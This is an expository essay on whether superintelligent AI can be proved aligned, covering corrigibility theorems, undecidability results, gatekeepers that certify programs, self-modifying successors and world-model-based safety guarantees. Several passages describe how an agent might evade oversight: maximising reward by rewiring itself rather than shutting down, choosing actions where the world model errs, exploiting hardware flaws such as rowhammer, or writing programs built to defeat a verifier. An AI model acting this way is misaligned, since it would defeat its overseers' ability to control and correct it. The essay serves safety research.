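The most demanding target is for a superintelligence to share human values completely, including the values people would reach after ideal reflection. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith argues that people need less than this. On his definition, people solve the problem if they avoid losing control to AI systems, gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, build superintelligent agents, and can safely draw on those agents' main useful abilities. The definition does not specify what motives the agents must have.

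The usual case for complete alignment assumes that nobody could restrain or correct a superintelligence, so even a small error in its values would eventually ruin the future. Carlsmith, however, thinks people can probably limit what a superintelligence is able to do and give it motives, such as a commitment not to lie, that restrain how it pursues its goals.

Carlsmith's definition is more realistic, but it is hard to turn into a theorem. Whether people lose control depends on every powerful AI system in the world, so no proof about one agent can settle it. Carlsmith also says that an AI has "gone rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its users nor its designers intended, and a proof would have to define what they intended. He replies that preventing the flagrant cases is often enough, but a theorem still needs an exact boundary between allowed and forbidden actions. A cautious boundary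 would also forbid some harmless actions, which would make the agent less useful.

A narrower target is corrigibility, meaning that an agent accepts correction and shutdown. If a corrigible grid agent had a flawed specification, the company could still stop it and fix the error. But even corrigibility may require some judgement about values. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that the right response to a shutdown request can depend on the circumstances. If the company turns off its agent during a storm and no human operator is ready, customers may lose power. The paper also drops the common requirement that an agent never cause its own shutdown, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it.

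Several researchers have proved that corrigible agents are possible under certain assumptions. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, designed a safety layer for agents of any ability and proved that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". In a hostile universe, an outside force may be strong enough to break the layer. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a construction that can make any goal corrigible, though it must be extended to cover new agents that the original agent creates.

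### Nayebi's theorems on corrigibility

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) sets five conditions for a corrigible agent. The agent must shut down when asked, not prevent people from asking, not try to bring about its own shutdown, create only agents that also respect shutdown, and otherwise pursue its task.

He first proves a negative result about agents that maximise a single stream of reward. In the environments he considers, the agent can shut down, which earns it nothing from then on, or rewire itself to receive more than twice the largest normal reward for ever. Some catastrophic states also earn it a positive reward. No reward function satisfies all five conditions in every such environment, because the agent maximises its reward by rewiring itself and gains nothing by shutting down.

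Nayebi then gives the agent five separate rewards, with weights α₁ to α₅. They are for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. His first theorem concerns a single round in which the agent can act at once, propose an action and wait for approval, or shut itself down. Waiting earns +1 and either of the other moves earns −1, so failing to wait costs the agent 2α₁. The theorem requires that

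α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅,

where B is the most that the task can be worth, for good or ill. Doubling both sides shows that not waiting costs more than the agent could possibly gain in truthfulness, caution and task reward together. With two similar conditions on the other weights, an agent that maximises the total always waits, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth.

This is close to assuming the conclusion, since the agent waits because waiting gives the highest total. The theorem does show that the conditions are compatible within one round and how large the weights must be. Whether a trained system would maximise this total is a harder question.

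A second theorem allows for errors. The probability of a violation in one round is at most Cε, where C depends on the margins by which the weights meet the three conditions. ε is the agent's planning error plus four times the largest error in its learned version of the total reward. If all three margins are 10 and ε is 0.01, the bound is 0.3%. Nayebi concludes that the remaining problem is ordinary machine learning: learning the rewards accurately. But the theorem requires a limit on the error over every possible history, and no finite test can establish that without further assumptions.

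The third theorem covers many rounds, as well as new agents that inherit the same five rewards, and its assumptions are much more restrictive. Let γ be the weight the agent gives to the next round's reward compared with the present one's. Each margin must exceed

2B_max γ/(1 − γ), where B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅.

If all three margins are at least m, then α₁ is at least 2m, and α₂, α₃ and α₄ are each at least m. B_max is therefore at least 5m, and the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/11. Increasing the gaps between the weights for agents that look further ahead, as Nayebi suggests, does not remove this limit, because B_max grows with the weights.

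A grid agent that decides once a minute would therefore have to give the next minute less than a tenth of the weight it gives the current one. The bound on violations also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹ for T rounds. This factor exceeds two billion after ten rounds, so the bound is uninformative unless the errors are extremely small.

Corrigibility also does not guarantee that an agent is beneficial. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good, and that an agent can do more good than harm without being corrigible. He shows that his agent's expected task value is at least zero in a single round without errors, under two further assumptions. One is that shutting down immediately does no harm on average, so the grid company would need operators ready to take over. The other is that the human always shuts the agent down when the proposed action has a lower expected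 value than shutdown, given what the human knows.

For many rounds, the corresponding guarantee requires the agent's expected task value to be at least B even in the worst case. B is also the maximum, so the guarantee applies only to an agent that always achieves the best possible result, and the formula then allows no error.

Even for a single round, the assumption about the human operators is strong when the agent is a superintelligence. They would have to estimate correctly, on average, what its proposals are worth, including proposals far beyond their understanding.

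## Do undecidability theorems rule such a proof out?

An AI agent is a program, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever do something forbidden. This does not rule out proving a superintelligence aligned, although some authors conclude that it does. The company that wants an agent for its power grid needs a proof about only one program, and its designers can choose that program.

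### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every case. The standard example is Alan Turing's halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Suppose an algorithm D always answered correctly. One could then write a program G that takes another program's code and uses D to check whether that program stops when it receives its own code. G loops for ever if D answers yes, and stops if D answers no. When G receives its own code, D's answer is wrong either way, so D cannot exist.

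Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result. It shows that a property of programs is undecidable if it depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and if some programs have it and others lack it. Alignment of behaviour meets both conditions once it is defined precisely.

The proof shows that an alignment checker could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose an algorithm could tell, for every program, whether it is aligned. Assume that a program that never does anything counts as aligned, and pick some misaligned program B. (If doing nothing counts as misaligned, pick an aligned B instead, and the argument is the same.) Now take any program M and input w, and write a new program that silently runs M on w and then, if M stops, behaves like B. The new program is misaligned if M stops, and aligned if M never stops, because then it never does anything. Checking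 whether the new program is aligned would therefore determine whether M stops on w, which no algorithm can do in general.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies this argument to harm. It describes a program that runs an arbitrary program and then harms people, so the harm occurs only if the arbitrary program halts. A general test for harmful programs would then solve the halting problem, and the paper concludes that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) is also pessimistic about containment, but it points out that this proof works only for arbitrary programs.

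### A safe and Goldbach's conjecture

Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper that reads the programs an AI assistant writes and decides which may run. One rule is that no program may ever open a certain safe. The assistant submits a program that checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the program obeys the rule if and only if the conjecture is true.

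Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps. It tried every even number up to 2,000,004, and the safe stayed shut. A control program, based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, opened the safe at step 1,001.

The conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. A proof of it would also certify this program, so nobody has shown that the program is impossible to certify. Undecidability means that no single method works for every program in an infinite family.

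Some programs behave correctly even though a particular proof system cannot prove that they do. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in Lean's logic and open the safe if it found one. If the logic is consistent, the safe stays shut forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no proof in Lean can show this. A proof in a stronger logic could, but a similar program that searched for a contradiction in the stronger logic would raise the same problem.

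### Three rules and their certificates

Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper needs a certificate for every verdict, and what it can certify depends on the rule.

Every violation of the rule against opening the safe has a certificate, which is the number of steps after which the safe opens. The gatekeeper checks it by running the program for that many steps. Some programs that obey the rule, however, have no certificate of compliance. If a program runs M on w and opens the safe when M stops, a certificate that the program is safe would also certify that M never stops on w. If such a certificate existed whenever M never stops, one could solve the halting problem by running M on w while searching for a certificate, because either M would stop or the search would succeed.

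A second rule concerns confidentiality. A program reads one of two secret memos and publishes a report, which must be the same whichever memo it read. The gatekeeper sees what the program publishes but not when. Here it can certify neither compliance nor violation in general:

- A program that publishes its secret only if M stops complies exactly when M never stops.
- Another program publishes a zero at once after reading the first memo, but after reading the second it waits until M stops. If M never stops, the second report stays blank, so the program breaks the rule exactly when M never stops.

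The third rule, that every request must eventually receive an answer, has the same problem. A program that answers request number n unless M stops within n steps complies exactly when M never stops. Another program, which answers nothing until M stops, breaks the rule exactly when M never stops.

Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can certify a category of visible behaviour exactly when a computer can list finite records of events that determine which programs belong to it. "Publishes a signed statement before acting" is such a category, because nothing the program does later can undo it. Designers can therefore make some rules easier to certify by requiring a visible action instead of forbidding an action.

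One can even write a safe program that a given gatekeeper will fail to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the gatekeeper never certifies an unsafe program, no such certificate exists, so the search never ends and the safe stays shut. The program is slightly longer than the gatekeeper's checking procedure. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a similar limit for single interactions with an AI system. Interactions that comply with a policy can be arbitrarily complex, and no fixed verifier can certify them all.

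### Time limits

In practice, operators can stop a program after a fixed number of steps. The gatekeeper can then check all three rules by running the program in a sealed environment up to that limit and observing what it does.

However, a gatekeeper that is always right can't be much faster than this in the worst case. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that runs the gatekeeper on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict predicts. If the verdict arrives well before the limit, the program has time to make it wrong. So an infallible gatekeeper must spend roughly the whole limit on this program, up to a constant factor on standard models of a computer. In a simulation with eight gatekeepers, only the one that ran each program for the full limit was right about the program built to defeat it. One that ran programs for half the limit was wrong at every limit tried.

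The same argument explains why the finite memory of real computers helps so little. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so a program that has not opened the safe after 2ᵐ steps has repeated a state and will never open it. But an ordinary laptop has more than 100 billion bits, so nobody could wait that long.

### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

A gatekeeper can avoid these limits if it may turn away some safe programs. Let P be the set of all programs that obey the rule, O the programs the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, and A the programs it does admit. It meets its obligations and admits nothing forbidden if

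O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some decidable set A lies between O and P. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, it is enough for every member of A to have a certificate. Neither kind of gatekeeper is possible for the rule about the safe when O includes every safe program, but the task can be easy when O is narrower.

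This theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, but it describes how real gatekeepers work. The Linux kernel accepts small extension programs, called eBPF programs, only if a verifier can prove them safe, and the verifier rejects some safe programs. In proof-carrying code, each program must come with its own safety proof.

The gatekeeper can reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on small finite models, using a crude rule that admits only models with no instruction to open the safe. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

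Pérez-Acle also measured how often short tests miss unsafe programs, using 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. An eight-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but it missed 30.2% of those with 24. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in total, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

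Longer tests did not remove the errors about confidentiality. Tests of 64 or more steps still rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on the programs' length. In the longest tests, every wrongly rejected program published the same endless sequence after either memo but at different speeds, so one report was always ahead of the other when the test stopped.

Programs that defeat a gatekeeper therefore rarely arise by chance, and Pérez-Acle calls the obstruction adversarial rather than typical. This is less reassuring if a capable AI writes the programs and may want to deceive the gatekeeper. Programs of two dozen random instructions are also a poor model of the software an AI agent would write.

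### One program or every program

Rice's theorem does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe. The thermostat's proof took one paragraph, and the proof about the seL4 kernel covers thousands of lines of code. Both programs belong to families with undecidable properties, but the designers wrote each program so that they could understand why it works.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They argue that formal verification works only for restricted classes of programs, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any computation and would take the state of the world as its input. But seL4 is written largely in C, which is also a general-purpose language, so whether a program can be verified depends on how it uses the language.

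A system can run arbitrary computations and still have provable properties. Suppose an agent can run any program inside a sealed environment, but can act only through a small gate that blocks every command to open a safe. A proof that the safe stays shut then has to cover the seal and the gate, but not the programs the agent runs. This works because opening the safe takes a single recognisable command. Harm to people is rarely so easy to recognise, since an agent might cause it through a series of ordinary messages. Specifying harm and modelling its causes would be difficult even if every question about programs were decidable.

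Computing time is a further constraint. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) shows that a verifier can be any two of sound, complete and tractable, but not all three. A sound verifier never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one certifies every aligned system, and a tractable one has a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

One of Agarwal's two arguments rests on known results about computation. Rice's theorem applies to systems that can carry out any computation. Agarwal acknowledges that today's language models are not strictly such systems, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. For these models, the argument relies on the fact that verifying a neural network is NP-hard, so no method is fast on every network unless P = NP.

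The other argument extends the limits of finite testing to every fast verifier. It assumes that a verifier learns about a system only from its outputs, and Agarwal's own example shows that the argument needs this assumption. Each system in the example outputs 1 when its input, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same output for every input except those between the two thresholds, so a tester may fail to tell them apart. A verifier that reads θ from the code needs only one comparison, so it is sound, complete and fast for this family of systems.

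### Systems that halt and systems that change

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem and propose that designers start from a finite set of models and operations they have proved aligned, and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. This would produce infinitely many systems, all of them aligned, which a computer could list one after another. Melo and colleagues also want every system to halt within a limited number of steps, so that somebody can always judge its output.

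Melo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a filter. A judge function takes an input and an output and returns true or false. If the judge rejects the model's output, the system returns a harmless default that the judge accepts. As long as the model and the judge both halt, the combined system always satisfies the judge, even if nobody understands the model. They acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. They also warn that an agent that calls a language model in a loop may never halt, and suggest a counter that forces it to stop.

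Halting is not enough to make alignment decidable. Consider a program that takes a number, checks whether it is a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and opens the safe if it is. This program halts on every input, but determining whether any input opens the safe would require settling the conjecture. Melo and colleagues get decidability by also fixing the length of the input, so that one could in principle try every input. In practice there are far too many, so the guarantee has to come from the proven parts and operations.

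Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that checking one finite machine is not enough if the system may rewrite itself into another. He cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can even list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. So no procedure could certify safety for all possible finite machines. But this again rules out only a procedure that covers every case, and a designer can restrict which machines the system may become.

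Gumbau Mezquita's main theorem concerns a rule Φ that turns each program into a modified successor. Φ is disruptive if it turns at least one program that has the desired property into one that lacks it, and if a program that never produces any output still lacks the property after the change. He proves that if Φ is disruptive and its effect depends only on what a program computes, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the program and its successor either both have the property or both lack it. The proof treats this agreement as a property of the original program and applies Rice's theorem to it.

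He concludes from this that even when a system is known to be safe, no algorithm can tell whether it will be safe after its next change. His own example shows that this does not follow. In that example, the property is that a program answers every input, and Φ turns every program into one that answers at most a single input. It is undecidable whether a program's status survives the change, but only because it is undecidable whether the program had the property to begin with. If the program is known to have it, the question is easy to answer because the successor never does.

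For other rules, his conclusion is correct. Suppose the property is that a program answers question 0, and Φ makes the successor respond to question 0 as the old program responded to question 1. Knowing that the old program answers question 0 then doesn't tell us whether the new one does. Whether a guarantee can survive self-modification therefore depends on the rule for making changes, and a designer can choose a rule that isn't disruptive. For instance, the system might replace a component only when a fixed checker accepts a proof that the replacement meets the same specification. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that his theorem does not apply to suitably restricted changes, but says that such restrictions reduce the system's capacity for self-improvement.

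He also argues that a system with a lasting guarantee must have stopped changing, and so would no longer be general. But by his definition, a system has stopped changing when the function it computes stays the same. Since a policy can depend on everything an agent has observed, an agent can keep learning forever under a fixed policy.

On balance, Melo and colleagues' approach withstands this criticism if self-modification is one of the proven operations. Gumbau Mezquita is right that checking only the original system would not be enough.

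### Can a system trust its successor?

An agent might also want to hand control to a successor that finds its own proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this case in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They call an agent "tiling" if it would approve a successor of the same design, which could then approve another, like tiles in a repeating pattern.

Suppose a grid agent acts only after it has found a proof, in a formal theory T, that the action is acceptable. It considers handing over to a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. The agent cannot check each of the successor's future actions because it does not yet know what they will be, only that the successor will have a proof in T for each one. To approve the successor, it must infer "this action is acceptable" from "T proves that this action is acceptable".

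Löb's theorem, from 1955, blocks this step. Write □φ for "T proves φ". The theorem says that, for any theory T that includes basic arithmetic,

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only if T can already prove P. If T proved this for every statement P, it would prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and hence 0 = 1. A consistent agent therefore cannot approve its successor on the general principle that whatever T proves is true.

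The agent could trust a successor that uses a weaker theory, because a strong theory can prove that a weaker one is sound. But that successor could trust only agents with a still weaker theory, and after enough generations the theory would be too weak to be useful. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, though they say these only partly solve the underlying problem.

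*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, replaces proof with probability. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes more. It treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. As a result, the algorithm learns to trust its future probabilities. Roughly, on the supposition that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it already gives the statement about 90% or more.

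Löb's theorem does not rule out this kind of trust, because the trust falls short of certainty. However, the guarantees hold only in the limit of unlimited computing time, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. It also forms beliefs but does not choose actions, so it is at most one part of an agent that could safely modify itself.

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about itself more than what its designers can prove about it. Suppose every successor must keep the same gate, which carries out an action only when given a valid proof in T that the action is acceptable. The designers can then prove that no generation ever takes an unacceptable action, assuming T is sound. Anyone who relies on Lean already makes the same kind of assumption.

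### Is alignment unsolvable?

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses several of these theorems in a broader case against alignment as a goal. He argues that human values do not define a fixed target, that nobody can guarantee alignment even with a precise target, and that aligned systems could still do harm together.

For the second claim, he cites work by Agarwal and by Alfonseca and colleagues, among others. He concedes that their results concern the worst case and do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify. His title is therefore stronger than his argument, which is that nobody can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use.

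Großmann defends using worst-case results by arguing that a general guarantee must also hold in rare and difficult cases, but this confuses two kinds of worst case. A guarantee about the grid agent must hold in the worst situation the agent could face, whereas the undecidability theorems concern the worst program someone could submit to a verifier, which the company does not have to buy.

His better objection is that any proof depends on a specification and a world model, and that an accurate world model is hard to obtain in an open and changing environment. This objection applies even to a program designed to be provable.

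## What can be proved with a formal model of the world?

Any proof about how an agent affects its surroundings needs a model of those surroundings. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of research proposals that make the model an explicit part of the design. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one that has a quantitative safety guarantee, which a verifier derives from a world model and a safety specification.

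### Model, specification and verifier

For the company's power grid, the world model would have to predict how each of the agent's possible actions would affect the lines and the customers. It only has to cover every effect that matters to the specification, and if possible it should overestimate dangers it cannot predict exactly. The specification would set an acceptable risk, such as one large blackout in a thousand years, which Dalrymple and colleagues think people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. The verifier then produces evidence that the agent keeps the risk within this limit in the model. A proof is the best evidence, but a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation also qualifies. It doesn't matter how developers made the agent or whether anybody understands it.

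Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges assess safety | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
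| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
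| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Tests that would cover every input if they ran for ever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | As level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | – | – | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

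Neither level 0 nor level 5 includes a world model, but at level 5 the specification has to hold whatever the world is like. A requirement that a program always sort a list correctly can meet this standard, but few requirements about harm can.

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Formal proofs don't need level 10, because people can rely on a simple program to check the proof instead of reading it themselves. Engineers can also mix levels, using a strict model of the grid's sensors and a looser one of its customers.

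People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an accurate model of human behaviour would be a general AI system, and they doubt that it could also be easy to interpret. They suggest specifying a set of things people might do, without assigning them probabilities, and requiring the guarantee to hold for all of them.

### A repair on the grid

Suppose the grid agent asks to switch off a line for a four-hour repair, and the specification allows this only if the probability of a blackout is at most 10 in 100,000. In the model, a blackout happens if a neighbouring line fails during the repair and demand is then high enough to overload the lines that remain. The neighbouring line fails with probability 1 in 1,000. At night, demand is high with probability 2%. If the two events are independent, the probability of a blackout is

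0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002,

or 2 in 100,000, so the verifier admits the repair. In the evening, when demand is high with probability 30%, the risk is 30 in 100,000 and the verifier refuses.

If the model instead allows customers to use any amount of power at any time, the verifier has to assume that demand is always high. The risk is then 100 in 100,000 at every hour, and the company can never repair the line. A more cautious model makes the guarantee more reliable but the agent less useful.

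The model may also be wrong. Let h be the modelled probability of harm, and suppose that with probability ε the model is wrong about this action, in which case anything could happen. The real probability of harm is at most

(1 − ε)h + ε.

For the night-time repair, an ε of 1% raises the bound from 2 in 100,000 to about 1%, a hundred times the permitted risk. Better verification would hardly help, because even a proof that h is zero would leave the bound at 1%. To meet the specification, the company would need to know that ε is no more than about 8 in 100,000.

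Over many actions the problem gets worse. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model satisfies it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

An agent that acts once a minute takes 525,600 steps a year. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for the year is only about 59%. Raising it to 99% requires an ε of about one in 52 million.

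This formula counts every error in the model as a disaster, so the agent may do much better. But ε also depends on which agent chooses the actions. Suppose the model is wrong about 100 of 10,000 possible actions. An agent choosing at random would pick one of these 1% of the time. An agent that looks for the best predicted result may pick them much more often, because some errors make an action look better than it is. A hostile agent that knew of the errors could pick one every time.

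Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching, while the system runs, for signs that the model is inaccurate, and handing control to a trustworthy backup when they appear. A backup is needed because operators can't simply switch off a power grid or a moving car. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period at a time. With ε at one in a million, the guarantee for a single day is 99.86%. But the daily risks add up to the same total over a year unless somebody finds and corrects errors in the model at each renewal.

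### Proofs from an untrusted agent

Writing a proof for every action would be far too much work for people, so Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that AI systems do it, including systems nobody trusts. Their argument depends on proofs being easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding a valid one can be extremely hard. Checking one is easy, as it is in Lean. The checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. An AI system cannot produce a valid proof of something false, however intelligent it is.

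George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in his 1998 thesis, and Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea from programs to physical actions. The grid company could put a secure controller on each circuit breaker, containing the specification, the world model and a proof checker. To open the breaker, the agent would send a request with a proof that the modelled risk is low enough. The controller would open the breaker only if the proof was valid, whatever the agent's intentions.

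Tegmark and Omohundro would like such controls throughout society. In one of their examples, a terrorist group uses AI to design and release a virus. With these controls, the design software would not produce the virus without a proof that it was safe for people, the DNA synthesiser would not make it, and the drones would not take off.

The argument shows that people can use an agent's proofs without trusting the agent. But the agent still chooses which of the permitted actions to propose, and a hostile one could choose the most harmful. It could also look for places where the hardware differs from its description. If Anyone Builds It's *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* gives a real example, the rowhammer attack. Someone might prove from a computer's circuit diagram that a program cannot change a certain memory cell. The program can still change that cell by rapidly changing the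 cells on either side, which disturbs it electromagnetically. The proof is valid for the circuit in the diagram, but real transistors behave slightly differently.

### The dispute over modelling the physical world

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that nobody will soon obtain strong guarantees about what AI systems do in the physical world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out bugs in its software, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

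Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The measurements needed to start such a simulation are also missing. Google researchers spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes of data. Even with a perfect proof about a DNA synthesiser, a buyer would need repeated physical inspections to know that the machine in the laboratory matched the one in the proof.

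Defenders reply that many useful guarantees don't require anything like this. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A synthesiser could meet this guarantee by checking each order against a list, without simulating a body. The reply works for known pathogens, but they also propose an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below some bound. Dickson's objection still applies to that proposal when the sequence is new.

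In the discussion that followed *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro argued that engineers can design physical systems so that they are possible to verify, just as programmers can avoid undecidable cases. He also pointed out that simulation is not the only way to predict a system. Consider a weight of mass m on an ideal spring of stiffness k, with position x and velocity v. Its energy,

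E = ½mv² + ½kx²,

never changes, so the weight can never be further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. This holds for ever, and nobody has to calculate the weight's path. One critic doubted that complex minds built from neural networks would have any such neat simplification. Omohundro agreed that their behaviour would be hard to predict in detail, but thought that engineers could still prove that it stays within limits.

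They also disagreed about whether physics can support a safety proof. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's concern that such a proof could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Omohundro considers this unlikely for ordinary devices, because known laws very accurately predict every experiment at everyday energies. But engineers rarely work directly from fundamental laws. As another participant pointed out, nobody has derived how water freezes from quantum field theory without relying on observations of water, and engineers often add large safety margins to cover effects they cannot model.

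Bridges are a better example for the defenders. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory has since cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Omohundro suggests writing engineers' design rules in Lean, so that an AI system can prove that its bridge follows them. Such a proof would be valuable, and it wouldn't require simulating every atom of the bridge. But people trust the rules because of long experience with bridges, and a superintelligent agent, unlike a bridge, might search for cases that the rules left out.

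Even in software, where an exact model is possible in principle, a program's surroundings can be too large to model. One participant in the discussion contrasted proving that a program is secure against attack with proving that it is harmless to everything else. A series of ordinary requests from the program might trigger an unknown bug in a database on the internet, so a proof of harmlessness would have to cover every system the program could reach.

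Dalrymple and colleagues also reply more generally that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the model down, but the assumptions could still be false. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a popular software-testing tool objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that it matches reality. The speaker recommends spending the effort on asking directly what could go wrong.

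The other reply is that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires the world to be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because a burglar needs only one way in and can improvise, while someone who guarantees that the house is secure has to consider every way in.

Part of the disagreement is about what the proofs are for. Omohundro said he wanted to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI systems. A critic welcomed this but said a misaligned system could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, and Omohundro agreed that this was a potentially huge problem. So even if every lock and power station had a sound proof, people would still need some other reason to trust the AI systems themselves.

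### Verifying neural networks

One way to prove something about the AI system itself is to verify its neural network. Typically, the user specifies a range of inputs, and the verifier tries to prove that all the resulting outputs have a certain property. For example, the grid company might want to show that a small network always opens a breaker when a line is hotter than 90 °C, whatever the other sensors read.

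A common method calculates the range of values that each unit in the network can take. If a unit computes max(0, 2a − b), where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.2, its output must be between 0.6 and 1.1. The verifier passes these ranges from layer to layer. The ranges tend to become too wide to prove anything, because the method doesn't account for how the units' values depend on one another. The verifier can then split the problem into cases according to which units output zero, but each unit it splits on can double the number of cases.

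An annual competition compares tools for verifying neural networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part in 2025 and the organisers used 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The networks behind leading AI agents are still far too large for these tools. According to *Formal Verification is Overrated*, even a small model with a few billion parameters is vastly larger than anything they can usefully verify.

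Neural network verification strengthens the proof that a policy meets its specification, but only for small networks and fairly simple relations between inputs and outputs. To prove anything about harm, engineers would also have to connect the network to a world model.

### Code and proofs written by AI

Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, proposes avoiding the difficulty by not deploying the most powerful networks. People would instead use them to discover useful methods and turn these into ordinary programs with proofs. In this approach, which he calls vericoding, a person writes the specification, and an AI system writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge this way. Critics doubt that explicit programs can match machine learning at what it does best, such as recognising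 objects in pictures.

In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), from Tegmark's group, AI models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. Models do better when they only have to complete the proof of an existing Dafny program. The best model's success rate on this task rose from about 68% to about 89% in just over a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the higher figure Tegmark quotes, 96%, counts every program that at least one of several models solved.

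On harder problems, AI systems in 2026 were still much better at writing correct code than at proving it correct. VeriContest, a set of 946 programming-contest problems in Rust, tests the two skills separately. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with one attempt per problem, wrote correct code for 92.18% of the problems but proved only 13.95% when given both the specification and correct code. Real software also consists of many programs that work together. *Vero* (2026) tests agents on whole collections of code and gives credit only if they prove every specification, because a program without a proof may break its specification.

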